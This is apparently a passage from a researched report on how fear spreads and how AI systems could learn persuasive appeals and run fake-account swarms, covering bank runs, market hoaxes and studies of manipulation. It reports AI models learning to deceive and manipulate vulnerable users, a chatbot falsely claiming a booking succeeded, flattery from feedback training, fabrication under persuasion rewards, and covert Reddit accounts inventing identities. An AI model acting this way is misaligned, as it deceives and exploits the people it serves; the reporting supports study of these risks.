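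Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, had 154 people pass messages along 14 chains. Half the chains discussed nuclear power and half discussed food additives, which people dread less. The first person in each chain read four articles with equal numbers of positive and negative statements, then wrote a message for the next person. Messages became more negative as they moved along the chains, though the increase was not statistically significant for food additives. In the nuclear chains, 74% of the statements people wrote were negative, compared with 65% in the food additive chains.

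To test a correction, the researchers also split each chain at the sixth position, giving one person only the previous message and another both the message and the original, balanced articles. Those who received the articles distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% for those who saw only the message, but their messages about nuclear power were not significantly less negative. The study had only seven chains about nuclear power, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Prior knowledge seemed to offer more protection, since people who knew more about a topic became less alarmed by negative messages.

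These experiments may exaggerate how well fear spreads online, because everyone in a chain has to write a message. On social media, most people can scroll past a warning, and those who repost it usually don't change the wording. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, used the same stories to test both retelling and sharing. When people had to retell a story, a version containing a threat survived better than a neutral one, but the threat made no detectable difference to whether other people said they would share it. A generally negative story did better in both cases. Acerbi used only one story of each kind, so the result may not hold for threats that affect people more directly.

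Frightening words in a headline may make people less likely to click on it. The website Upworthy used to show different visitors different headlines for the same story and count the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, with more than 205 million showings of headlines. Each negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%. The average rate was 1.39%, so this is an increase from about 139 to 142 clicks for every 10,000 people who saw a headline. But words associated with fear slightly lowered the rate, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

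They suggest that people choose what to read and what to share for different reasons, since sharing is public and reading is private. That could be why Li and colleagues found that Weibo posts on one topic were reposted more when they used fearful moral language. Both studies relied on word lists, which miss frightening headlines that contain none of the listed words.

False reassurances can also spread faster than true warnings. They did in *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, where players in a game could tell their neighbours that they were safe or in danger from a disaster that might strike. In a follow-up, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, false reassurances again spread further in the first round when a disaster was coming, but warnings spread further once players had some experience. Stress doesn't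 necessarily make people pass on more alarm either. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, which used the same material on triclosan as Moussaïd and colleagues, concluded that stress makes people pass on less.

### Why most alarms die out

How far a warning travels depends on how many new people share it because of each person who has shared it already. If that number is R on average, one post leads to R more sharers, they lead to R × R more, and so on:

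total sharers = 1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), as long as R is below 1

| R | Total sharers, including the first |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |

When R is close to 1, a small change in it has a large effect on the total number of shares. Suppose each share reaches 100 people, and eight in every 1,000 people who see the warning share it, so R is 0.8. If one more person in 1,000 shares it, R rises to 0.9 and the total doubles from five to ten. For a dull post, the same increase of 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.2, raises the total only from 1.11 to 1.25.

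When R is 1 or above, the formula no longer applies, because each round of sharing is on average at least as large as the one before. If R stayed at that level, growth would stop only when there was no one left to reach, but R usually falls well before then. This happens partly because the news gets old and the people most interested in a warning tend to share it first. Their friends also often know each other, so later shares increasingly reach people who have already seen it.

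Most posts never get close to an average of one further share per share. Even when Acerbi asked people directly whether they would share a story, they said yes only 18% of the time when sharing with friends and 27% when sharing anonymously. In a real feed, many people would not have read the story at all. If each share leads to 0.9 more on average and people decide independently, about four posts in ten still get no further shares by chance, while a few spread a long way and pull up the average.

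A manipulator can use automated accounts to start a rumour in many places at once. But if each person who shares it prompts, on average, fewer than one other person to share it (R below 1), the number of real people who share it grows only in proportion to the number of starting points.

### When fear makes itself true

Unlike most false warnings, a false warning that a bank will fail can come true if enough people believe it. *Stablecoins and the Emerging Hybrid Monetary Ecosystems* (2025) explains this using the Diamond–Dybvig model, a standard economic account of bank runs. In normal times, only people who need their money withdraw it, and the bank can pay them. But if people expect others to withdraw, they rush to get their own money out before the bank runs out.

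In an invented example, a bank owes its depositors $100 million. It has $20 million in cash and has lent out the other $80 million, which borrowers will repay in full over several years. It would get only 70 cents on the dollar by selling those loans today. The bank can pay the first $20 million of withdrawals without loss. But if everyone demands their money at once, it can raise only $76 million ($20 million plus 70% of $80 million), and the last depositors in the queue lose a total of $24 million.

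A depositor who expects more than a fifth of the money to leave should therefore withdraw, even if he believes the bank's loans are sound. Otherwise he can safely stay. The shopkeeper who thought the rumour was nonsense was sensible to withdraw his money if his neighbours were about to believe it, and his withdrawal gave them another reason to worry. A manipulator only has to change what people expect each other to do, which may be much easier than changing a long-held political belief.

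Panic buying works in a similar way. Suppose a town's 1,000 households each buy one bag of flour a week, and the shop gets 1,200 bags. If 250 households buy one extra bag, demand reaches 1,250 and the shelf is empty by the weekend, even for people who didn't believe the rumour. But the next delivery refills the shelf and households with spare flour buy less for a while, so the shop recovers more easily than a bank that has sold its loans at a loss.

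### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served many American technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023. Its depositors withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025). The bank had real problems, since its investments had lost value and many of its deposits exceeded the government insurance limit. Its customers also knew each other and talked on Twitter.

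Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, examined whether Twitter made things worse for other American banks. Banks that people had discussed a lot on Twitter before the run lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during it. Those that also had the usual weaknesses lost more deposits that quarter. The researchers relied mainly on share prices because they lacked hourly data on withdrawals.

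The order of events is consistent with depositors influencing each other. Cookson and colleagues found that the first burst of tweets used Silicon Valley Bank's stock ticker, which suggests that investors posted them, and that tweets using the bank's ordinary name surged later that day. Users who described themselves as founders or entrepreneurs joined in after the first burst. From 8 to 13 March, people posted 6,528 tweets that mentioned the bank along with words such as "withdraw", about five times as many as for the next most discussed bank.

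The amount of discussion seems to have mattered more than its tone. In their 2025 revision of the study, Cookson and colleagues concluded that heavy Twitter discussion predicted losses over the following hours, but that negative sentiment did not amplify the risk. Their 2023 draft had reported a larger gap between banks (6.6 points) and a fall in share prices within minutes of negative tweets. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain. Banks that attract a lot of discussion may also differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

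*Risky Tweets in Quiet Times* (Gam, Liu and Xu, 2026) supports this with evidence from quieter years, using data on listed American banks from 2009 to 2022. When a bank's profits fell, it tended to lose some of its less stable deposits. This response was 74% stronger for the third of banks with the most Twitter attention than for the third with the least. Attention mattered over three times as much as negative sentiment. But attention made no difference when profits were better than normal, and it did not affect stable core deposits, many of which are insured.

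Gam and colleagues think attention works by making depositors aware that others are watching the bank too. They got similar results when they compared banks that were alike in other ways, which makes the explanation more convincing. But neither study tested a false rumour. Most of the alarm about Silicon Valley Bank concerned real losses, so its collapse doesn't show that someone could bring down a healthy bank by inventing a story.

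### Hoaxes that moved markets for minutes

Investors also react to what they expect others to do, but share prices can recover quickly from a false report. On 22 May 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread on Twitter. One widely followed account posted it at 10:06 a.m., and by 10:10 the American stock market had fallen 0.26%, but it then recovered, according to The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter*. Kertscher's fact-check for PolitiFact found that local authorities had debunked the report within 20 minutes.

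The fact-checking site Snopes says only that the image "may have" caused the dip. This caution is sensible because share prices often move by a quarter of a percent for no obvious reason. But gold and US government bonds briefly rose at the same time (West Hawaii Today, 2023). Investors typically buy both when they are afraid, so the image probably did have some effect.

An earlier hoax did more damage without any image. In April 2013, someone apparently hacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured the president. Users retweeted the message about 4,000 times in less than a minute. According to *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014), the market fell by about 1% in a couple of minutes, losing $130 billion in value, and took about as long to recover. Automated trading may have contributed. A trusted news agency's name may have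 helped the hoaxer more than a convincing picture would have, though two incidents are too few for a firm comparison.

Once investors knew there had been no explosion, they could make money by buying the underpriced shares, so prices recovered. People who sold in those few minutes lost out, but the companies were unharmed.

### Testing AI-written rumours about banks

In February 2025, the British research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published a test of AI-written rumours. They used AI to create false headlines, websites and social media posts suggesting that people's money was not safe, and showed samples to customers of British banks. Cyprus Mail reports that a third said they were "extremely likely" to move their money and another 27% "somewhat likely". Roughly 80% said they were likely to share the material, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Study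 suggests AI-generated 'fake news' could harm banks* (2025).

These figures are stated intentions, and nobody moved any money. Moving an account is harder than saying "extremely likely", because it means finding another bank and perhaps giving up a good interest rate. The figure for sharing is particularly hard to believe. If 80% of people who saw a rumour shared it, and each share reached two new people, R would be 1.6 and almost every such rumour would spread across the country.

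The two firms also estimated that £10 of social media advertising could move as much as £1 million in deposits. They based this on the cost of advertising, the number of people likely to see it and customers' average deposits. The amount moved also depends on how many people withdraw their money. Suppose £10 pays for 1,000 people to see a post, and each has £10,000 in the bank. Moving £1 million would require one in ten of them to withdraw everything. If one in 10,000 did, £10 would move £1,000 on average. That could still be worthwhile for someone who wanted to harm the bank, but it would be far from starting a run.

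Recent rumours about banks show how hard it is to measure the effect of alarm on behaviour. In July 2026 a false message that Nigeria's Access Bank was shutting down went viral on social media and WhatsApp. Nairametrics' *Access Bank dismisses shutdown rumour, vows to track those behind it* (2026) reported the bank's denial but didn't mention any unusual withdrawals. In Russia, where videos were urging people to withdraw their cash, demand for cash rose in 2026. According to 360.ru's *Фейк* ("Fake"), the head of the central bank attributed the rise to mobile internet outages and tax changes as well as anxiety about rumours. She had an obvious interest in playing down any panic, but one would also expect the rise to have several causes.

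### Where fear gives a manipulator the most leverage

Fear is most useful to a manipulator when people gain by acting before others do, can act within minutes, and can't easily undo the damage. A bank with real losses, many uninsured deposits and customers who talk to each other meets all three conditions. Making a whole population slightly more anxious is much less useful, because the Facebook experiment found tiny effects and anxious people may not do anything in particular.

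Debunking a rumour quickly matters more in a bank run than in a market scare. At the average rate of the run on Silicon Valley Bank, customers would have withdrawn more than half a billion dollars in the 20 minutes it took to debunk the Pentagon image. Even a prompt denial that everyone believes may do little, because people can still expect others to act on the rumour.

A guarantee works better because it removes the reason to act before everyone else. After the American authorities guaranteed all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits, the panic subsided and money flowed into the government-run bank that replaced the failed one, according to *Stablecoins and the Emerging Hybrid Monetary Ecosystems*. Depositors did not have to believe that the old bank had been sound. In the flour example, a limit of one bag per household would have a similar effect, since everyone could count on getting one.

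Most depositors are also slow to move their money, which protects banks from rumours. AI systems that manage people's accounts could weaken this protection by moving deposits automatically. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make a mass withdrawal by AI systems unlikely any time soon.

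## How a system could learn which appeals work

A system that learns by trial and error doesn't need to understand why an appeal works, whereas someone who starts a rumour about a bank probably understands why frightened depositors would rush to withdraw their money. If alarming messages get more reactions than calm ones, the system will end up producing alarming messages, even if nobody has given it a list of human biases.

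### Try, measure, adjust

The system tries several versions of a message, measures how people react, uses the successful versions more often, and then tries new variations on them. It can also track results separately for different groups, or for each person if it has enough data.

Suppose a campaign wants people to visit its page about a new water charge. Message A gives the cost, £40 a year. Message B accuses the council of hoping nobody would notice. The campaign's system shows each message to 1,000 people, and A gets 20 clicks while B gets 30. The system then shows B to most people, but keeps trying other messages on a few in case one does better. B works by provoking outrage, but the system has recorded only the click rates, 2% for A and 3% for B.

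Even that could be luck, because two equally good messages would differ by ten clicks or more about 15% of the time. Tailoring messages to groups makes the problem worse. With ten equal groups, only 100 people in each would see each message, so the system would be comparing about two clicks with three. Testing more messages also produces more flukes. If the campaign tried 1,000 messages on 1,000 people each, and all had a true click rate of 2%, the message with the most clicks would get about 35 by chance and look better than B.

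With enough data, a system can learn which appeals work. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a language model that learned to write advertisements from data on how real ads had performed. Its training method, reinforcement learning, adjusts a model towards whatever earns a higher score. In a large live test on Facebook, advertisers who had access to the model got significantly higher click rates. The test did not measure what readers believed.

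### Steering people in simple games

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether a system, the "adversary", could learn to steer people's choices. Training the adversary on people directly would have taken too long because it needed a huge number of practice rounds, so they first trained a neural network to imitate how people had played a game, using data from 484 players in the first case. The adversary practised on this network and then played against real people.

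In the first game, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares, hoping for a smiley face worth one cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay, and it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. Its goal was to make people prefer one of the squares. They chose that square 70% of the time, although with equal rewards we might expect 50%. The adversary had learned on its own to reward the target square until people settled on it, then to assign the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose it.

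In the second game, players had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary raised the average number of mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7 by changing only the timing of the rare shapes.

The third was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round, a player could hand over some of 20 units of money. The experimenters tripled the amount handed over, and the adversary chose how much to give back. When the researchers trained the adversary to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first to win trust, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. The same method can also serve a benign goal. When they trained the adversary to make the final earnings equal, it narrowed the gap between the two sides.

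These games are very different from politics. In the games with squares and investments, the adversary set the rewards and saw each choice immediately. Players choosing between squares had no long-held loyalty to either one, and no friends or newspapers trying to change their minds. Dezfouli described the research as "theoretical" in a news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where he worked.

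The adversary also depended on a good model of its opponent. In simulations of the first game, an adversary trained against a model of human players got that model to choose the target 76.4% of the time, while an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got it to do so only 58.1% of the time. A campaign would need a good model of how voters change their minds, which is much harder to build than a model of people choosing squares.

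### Changing what people want

A recommender that earns rewards over weeks can gain by making its users easier to please. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, call this an induced preference shift. In simple form, the system maximises:

long-run engagement = Σ (value of item t to the user, given the user's tastes at time t)

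The user's tastes at time t depend partly on what the system has already shown.

In an invented example, a man watches gardening videos for ten minutes a day and would watch political videos for only five. But each day of political videos makes him want another half minute of them the next day. A system that maximizes his viewing time for one day shows him gardening. Over 30 days, gardening brings 300 minutes of viewing and politics brings 367.5, so a system that maximizes his viewing time for the month shows him politics.

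Carroll and colleagues propose also scoring the recommendations by tastes that the system hasn't influenced:

penalised score = engagement under current tastes + a × engagement under original tastes + b × engagement under "natural" tastes

Natural tastes are those the user would have developed under random recommendations. The weights on the two extra terms are a and b. By the man's original tastes, a month of politics is worth only 150 minutes. If a is 1 and b is 0, gardening scores 600 and politics 517.5, so even the far-sighted system keeps recommending gardening videos.

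The researchers tested the idea on simulated users, giving all three terms equal weight:

| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-run system got the most engagement, but it did so by showing users things they would originally have found worthless. The penalty largely fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the reduction slight, though a company that depends on advertising revenue might not consider it slight.

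The simulation shows that the incentive can work as the theory predicts, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real life. The researchers deliberately gave the simulated users tastes that were worth shifting, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. The penalty would also count against some welcome changes, such as a user coming to love opera because a recommender kept suggesting it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) similarly warns that chatbots that learn each user's tastes could gradually shift those tastes in commercially or politically valuable directions.

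### Learning whom to manipulate

Chatbots can also learn from users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot acting as a therapist. Most rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were "gameable", the model learned to recognise them from details about their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while treating everyone else properly.

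If 980 of 1,000 users are pleased by sound advice and 20 by encouragement of harm, a model that treats everyone the same pleases at most 980, while one that can tell the two groups apart pleases all 1,000. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often didn't detect the change, because they rarely contain the cues that set off the bad behaviour.

Attempts to prevent manipulation had mixed results. In one setting, a chatbot that failed to book a ticket learned to tell users it had succeeded. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the lying stopped, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead.

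No real users took part, and the researchers chose the 2% figure rather than estimating how many people are vulnerable. They also tried rewarding the model over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training became too unstable to produce notably more manipulation. Their results therefore concern manipulation for quick approval more than long-term scheming.

A milder version of the problem reached real users in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the model's training, along with other changes that may have contributed. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in trials rated it well and OpenAI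 launched it. The feedback loop had led the model to exploit a real human weakness without anyone intending it, but many users noticed and complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update.

### Deception as a by-product of winning

Competition for an audience can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model simulated an audience of 20 people with different life stories, who chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou trained the models on the versions that most of the audience preferred. One training method also taught the models to predict the audience's comments.

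El and Zou's headline figures pair some gains with harms from a different model or training method. Results from the training that included comments can be matched properly:

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Problem measured | Share of texts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% → 6.4% |
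| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The best-known result is a 188.6% rise in disinformation, from 1.7% to 4.8%. Some of the falsehoods were small. For example, one post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, while the source article said at least 78. The models produced these falsehoods even though the researchers had instructed them to stay truthful. However, Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular.

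The results also depended on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Populist language in election messages and misrepresentation in sales pitches increased again, but disinformation in election messages did not increase on average. Real people preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its win rate in the simulation, but they compared only product descriptions, and nobody tested the political messages on voters.

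In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had models argue for conviction in historical London trials before a simulated juror. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count the claims the models made up. During training, they rewarded the models only for raising the juror's belief that the defendant was guilty.

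The smaller of the two main models could raise a sceptical juror's belief from 10% to 59% before training and to 96% afterwards. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication. Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate, because the models also became worse at recognising their own false claims.

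Wei and colleagues found that explaining the forbidden tactics to a model helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. Subtracting points for forbidden tactics more than halved their use, but the models also gained much less persuasive power. The best compromise combined penalties with written guidance and examples of honest persuasion. A company can therefore make its model persuade more honestly by changing what it rewards, but a campaign that doesn't care about honesty has no reason to give up persuasive power.

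### Why the loop falls short of control

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) suggest in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that, with enough feedback, groups of AI-run accounts could run "millions of micro-A/B tests" and spread the winning messages faster than humans could. Some people go further and fear that this testing would eventually let its operator steer a population almost at will.

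In the water charge example, how easily the campaign can learn which message works better depends on what it can measure. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference between a 2% and a 3% click rate, it needs to show each message to about 3,800 people. If message B also wins one extra vote for every 1,000 people who see it, in an otherwise tied race, detecting that effect with the same probability would take about 3.9 million people per message, even if the campaign could see how everyone voted. Because ballots are secret and elections are years apart, the campaign would have to rely on surveys or quicker measures such as clicks.

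Clicks are a poor proxy for votes, because people also click on things that annoy them and share posts to mock them. If the accusation against the council mostly attracts people who already hate the council, the system will keep refining a message that gets more clicks but changes nobody's mind.

An operator could avoid the wait for slow feedback by training the system on simulated people, as Dezfouli and colleagues did. How well this works depends on how accurate the simulation is, and its errors can be hard to spot. After enough training, the system may exploit quirks of the simulated people that real people don't share.

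*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether training a model to prefer the more effective arguments makes it more persuasive. In the experiment, 835 people read texts on ten divisive issues. Training a small model on examples of persuasive arguments increased its effect on attitudes by 0.30 SD. Further training on pairs of arguments, which taught the model to prefer the one that had moved earlier readers more, added only 0.03 SD, which was not statistically significant. This was a single round of training on old data, so a system that kept collecting fresh reactions might do better. But the result suggests that a round of such training does not always bring a large gain.

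People also change in response to what a system does. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users who felt a chatbot was manipulating them with flattery stopped conversing with it and used it only for practical tasks. A system can adapt, but its earlier data no longer reflect how its audience responds. Rival campaigns running their own feedback loops would change the audience further.

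Most of these training experiments used small models. A more capable system could start with better guesses and so need fewer trials, but it still couldn't see how individuals voted in a secret ballot, and voters would still change their minds for unrelated reasons. The loop is better suited to fraud, because a fraudster learns within hours whether a message brought in money, which is the fraudster's goal.

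## Fake crowds: AI-run accounts and the appearance of agreement

A post from one stranger looks like one person's opinion, however well an AI system learns to word it, but when a hundred apparent strangers post the same view, it looks like what the town thinks. Someone who controls all hundred accounts can benefit from this apparent agreement even if no single post is especially persuasive.

### Why ten voices persuade more than one

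People often treat what others say or do as evidence, a tendency psychologists call social proof. This is usually sensible. If ten people who don't know each other all say a bridge is closed, it probably is, because they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake separately.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a factory has polluted a river. She also thinks a local resident is twice as likely to report dead fish if the factory has polluted the river as if it hasn't. By Bayes' rule, each independent report doubles the odds of pollution. One report raises them from even to 2 to 1, and ten raise them to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. If one resident wrote all ten from different accounts, they count as only one report, and the odds should be 2 to 1.

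| Who wrote the ten reports | Odds of pollution | What the reader should believe |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent residents | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| One resident with ten accounts | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| An operator who would post them whether or not they were true | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Ten real people can also be worth fewer than ten witnesses, for example if they all read the same newspaper. When people estimate a number, such as the size of a demonstration, a standard formula gives the number of independent estimates that would be as accurate on average:

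effective number of voices = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of people and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two people's errors, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. Ten people with a correlation of 0.5 are only as informative as 1.8 independent people. Even at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand people are only as informative as 9.9 independent ones, and a larger crowd could never exceed ten. A manipulator could therefore make a genuine crowd less informative by giving its members the same false report to repeat.

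The average of many people's judgements can be more accurate than an expert's, but only if the judgements are largely independent. In their 2026 article on AI swarms, Schroeder and colleagues argue that people may treat an artificial consensus as stronger evidence than it is, and then add to it by repeating the claim.

The evidence is less clear on how badly people overcount. Experiments by Atkisson and colleagues and by Brand and colleagues produced different results on how easily meaningless signs of popularity mislead people, and neither group tested whether people notice when several voices belong to one person.

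### What makes a swarm different from a botnet

Older campaigns often used botnets, networks of automated accounts that repeat material on a fixed schedule. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms. A botnet might post "Scrap the water charge" 500 times. In a swarm, an account posing as a retired plumber could chat about gardening for months, complain about his water bill, and answer neighbours who disagree.

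They also warn of harms other than fake agreement. A swarm could give each community a different false picture of events, harass a journalist until she withdrew from public life, or spread doubts about courts and election officials until postponing an election seemed acceptable. It could also fill the web with fabricated text that future language models would learn from. For this last harm, they cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The articles appear to be meant for the programs that collect text for AI systems.

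Schroeder and colleagues call the proposed pathways "conditional claims that may materialize". They think the harms are most likely where platforms reward coordinated messages of unclear origin and value engagement over authenticity. Some harms could shrink if people move to smaller communities or rely more on verified news outlets. Platforms would also have a commercial reason to intervene if fake accounts drove users away, though probably not enough reason to remove them all.

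They make no such qualification for an important step in the argument, that people faced with an apparent consensus update their opinions more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence. Coppock's experiments give some reason to doubt this as a general rule, since people on both sides moved toward the evidence they read. But those experiments didn't set evidence against an apparent majority.

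A paper from October 2026 offers a way to judge how close real campaigns are to this description. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, study the risks for Africa, with Mali and Ethiopia as their main cases. They treat the features of a swarm as matters of degree and place campaigns on four levels:

| Level | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
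| AI-assisted content | People use AI to write, translate or vary messages |
| Coordinated fake personas | Accounts with different identities post aligned content, mostly under human direction |
| Adaptive campaign | Agents change messages or targets in response to reactions, with less supervision |
| Goal-revising swarm | Agents also change their intermediate goals and reassign tasks among themselves |

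By this standard, neither a flood of AI-written posts nor one person using a chatbot to run twenty accounts is a swarm. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, and they consider the fourth level speculative. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a successful swarm would be hard to recognise.

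They expect operations that combine people and AI to come first. People can supply local knowledge, established accounts and a reputation, while AI supplies volume and translation. One state-backed campaign they cite published more articles when it began using AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

Many people in Africa are also beyond the direct reach of fake accounts. About 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. But those who are online include many journalists, officials and religious leaders. If a radio presenter repeats what "everyone" is saying online, offline listeners cannot look at the accounts behind the claim.

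AI models perform worse in many African languages, so a fake persona may make mistakes that give it away. But software for detecting fake accounts and checking facts is often weaker in those languages too.

### Agents that coordinate without detailed instructions

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues at the University of Southern California and elsewhere tested whether AI agents would work together if given only a goal. They simulated a social network with 50 agents, all run by language models. Ten had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of the 40 shared the campaign's politics and half opposed them.

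The researchers tested three versions of the simulation. In the first, the ten campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met every five rounds to review their results and agree on a strategy. The researchers ran each version three times, for 50 rounds each time.

| Version | Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | Original posts containing the hashtag | Re-shares by ordinary agents per campaign post |
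|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 82% | 42% | 0.75 |
| Known teammates | 96% | 47% | 1.02 |
| Strategy meetings | 94% | 54% | 1.19 |

On several measures, the agents coordinated almost as closely when they knew who their teammates were as when they held meetings. Some explained that they were re-sharing a post because teammates had already done so. An operator might therefore need to do little more than tell the agents who their teammates are. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, said such coordination was "already technically possible", according to The Washington Times (2026).

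The simulation is much weaker evidence about whether a campaign would persuade people, because its targets were also language models. They were unusually responsive, with each campaign post getting about one re-share from 40 ordinary agents, whereas a typical tweet gets none. Agents could also use the hashtag without agreeing with the campaign, and the hashtag percentages include the campaign's own posts.

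Even in this favourable setting, the campaign had trouble reaching beyond its supporters. Over 80% of the agents who shared its politics adopted the hashtag after exposure to only ten campaign posts, while opponents needed many more. Better coordination brought more re-shares, but not more comments or a more varied audience. In TechLetters' *We ran the first fully autonomous end-to-end information operation*, agents ran a whole campaign from planning to amplification, but the users were again simulated.

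Groups of language models can also form shared conventions, according to earlier experiments that Orlando and colleagues review. A group's convention can change suddenly once enough members adopt a new one, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms could push human groups past such a tipping point.

An invented club with 90 members shows how this could happen. One member will criticise the chairman once ten others have done so, another once eleven have, and so on up to the last member, who waits for 99. If nine fake accounts criticise him, nobody joins in. If ten do, the first member speaks, which prompts the second, and the criticism spreads until all 90 members have joined in. But if the member who was waiting for eleven critics moves away, the protest stops after one real person. Small differences in a group can therefore determine whether the same ten accounts prompt everyone to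 join in or almost no one, and an outsider would struggle to know these differences in advance.

Tipping points could also cause trouble for a swarm's operator. Schroeder and colleagues warn that the agents might adopt new norms of their own and abandon the limits their designers set.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

AI-run accounts have argued with real people who didn't know the accounts were run by AI. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran such accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion for others to challenge. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind.

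The accounts used several language models. For some comments, another AI system first estimated the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. For others, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and an AI judge picked the one to publish.

After the study became public, Reddit let the forum's moderators release the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them from 33 accounts and found that 42.9% claimed an identity for the writer, such as a profession or a personal history, and 46.1% referred to the other person's identity. The claims about the writer were invented, since a language model has no profession or personal history. For example, accounts posed as a trauma counsellor and as survivors of traumatic events.

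About 65% of the comments appealed to personal experience and 75% to outside sources such as laws or research, but only 4% to formal qualifications. Jaidka and Ahmed also looked for reasoning that could exploit cognitive biases. They found that 43.8% of comments used a vivid example in place of evidence about how common something was, and 24.4% showed confirmation bias, which here meant dismissing evidence against the writer's own case.

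These figures describe the comments, not their effect on readers. A language model labelled the comments. Its labels on biases agreed closely with those of two human checkers, but the researchers had used the same examples to improve its instructions. Jaidka and Ahmed say the accounts disagreed and claimed authority much more than people on the forum usually do, but they took their figures for people from earlier papers on other threads. The forum also asks for some disagreement.

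The accounts changed some minds, with publicly reported totals of 6 to 12 deltas per account. The released data don't link each comment to a method, so they don't show which models or methods earned the deltas.

The experiment also provides little evidence about fake crowds. Its 1,532 comments were spread across 1,515 threads, so the accounts almost never backed each other up. It tested whether one invented person could win an argument without the other fake accounts that would voice agreement in a swarm.

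The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. When the moderators made it public in April 2025, users objected that nobody had asked for their consent, that the forum banned undisclosed AI accounts, and that the researchers had profiled them and made up painful personal experiences for the AI accounts. At least some of the agents had instructions to disregard ethical considerations. Reddit's chief legal officer called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The lead researcher received a formal warning.

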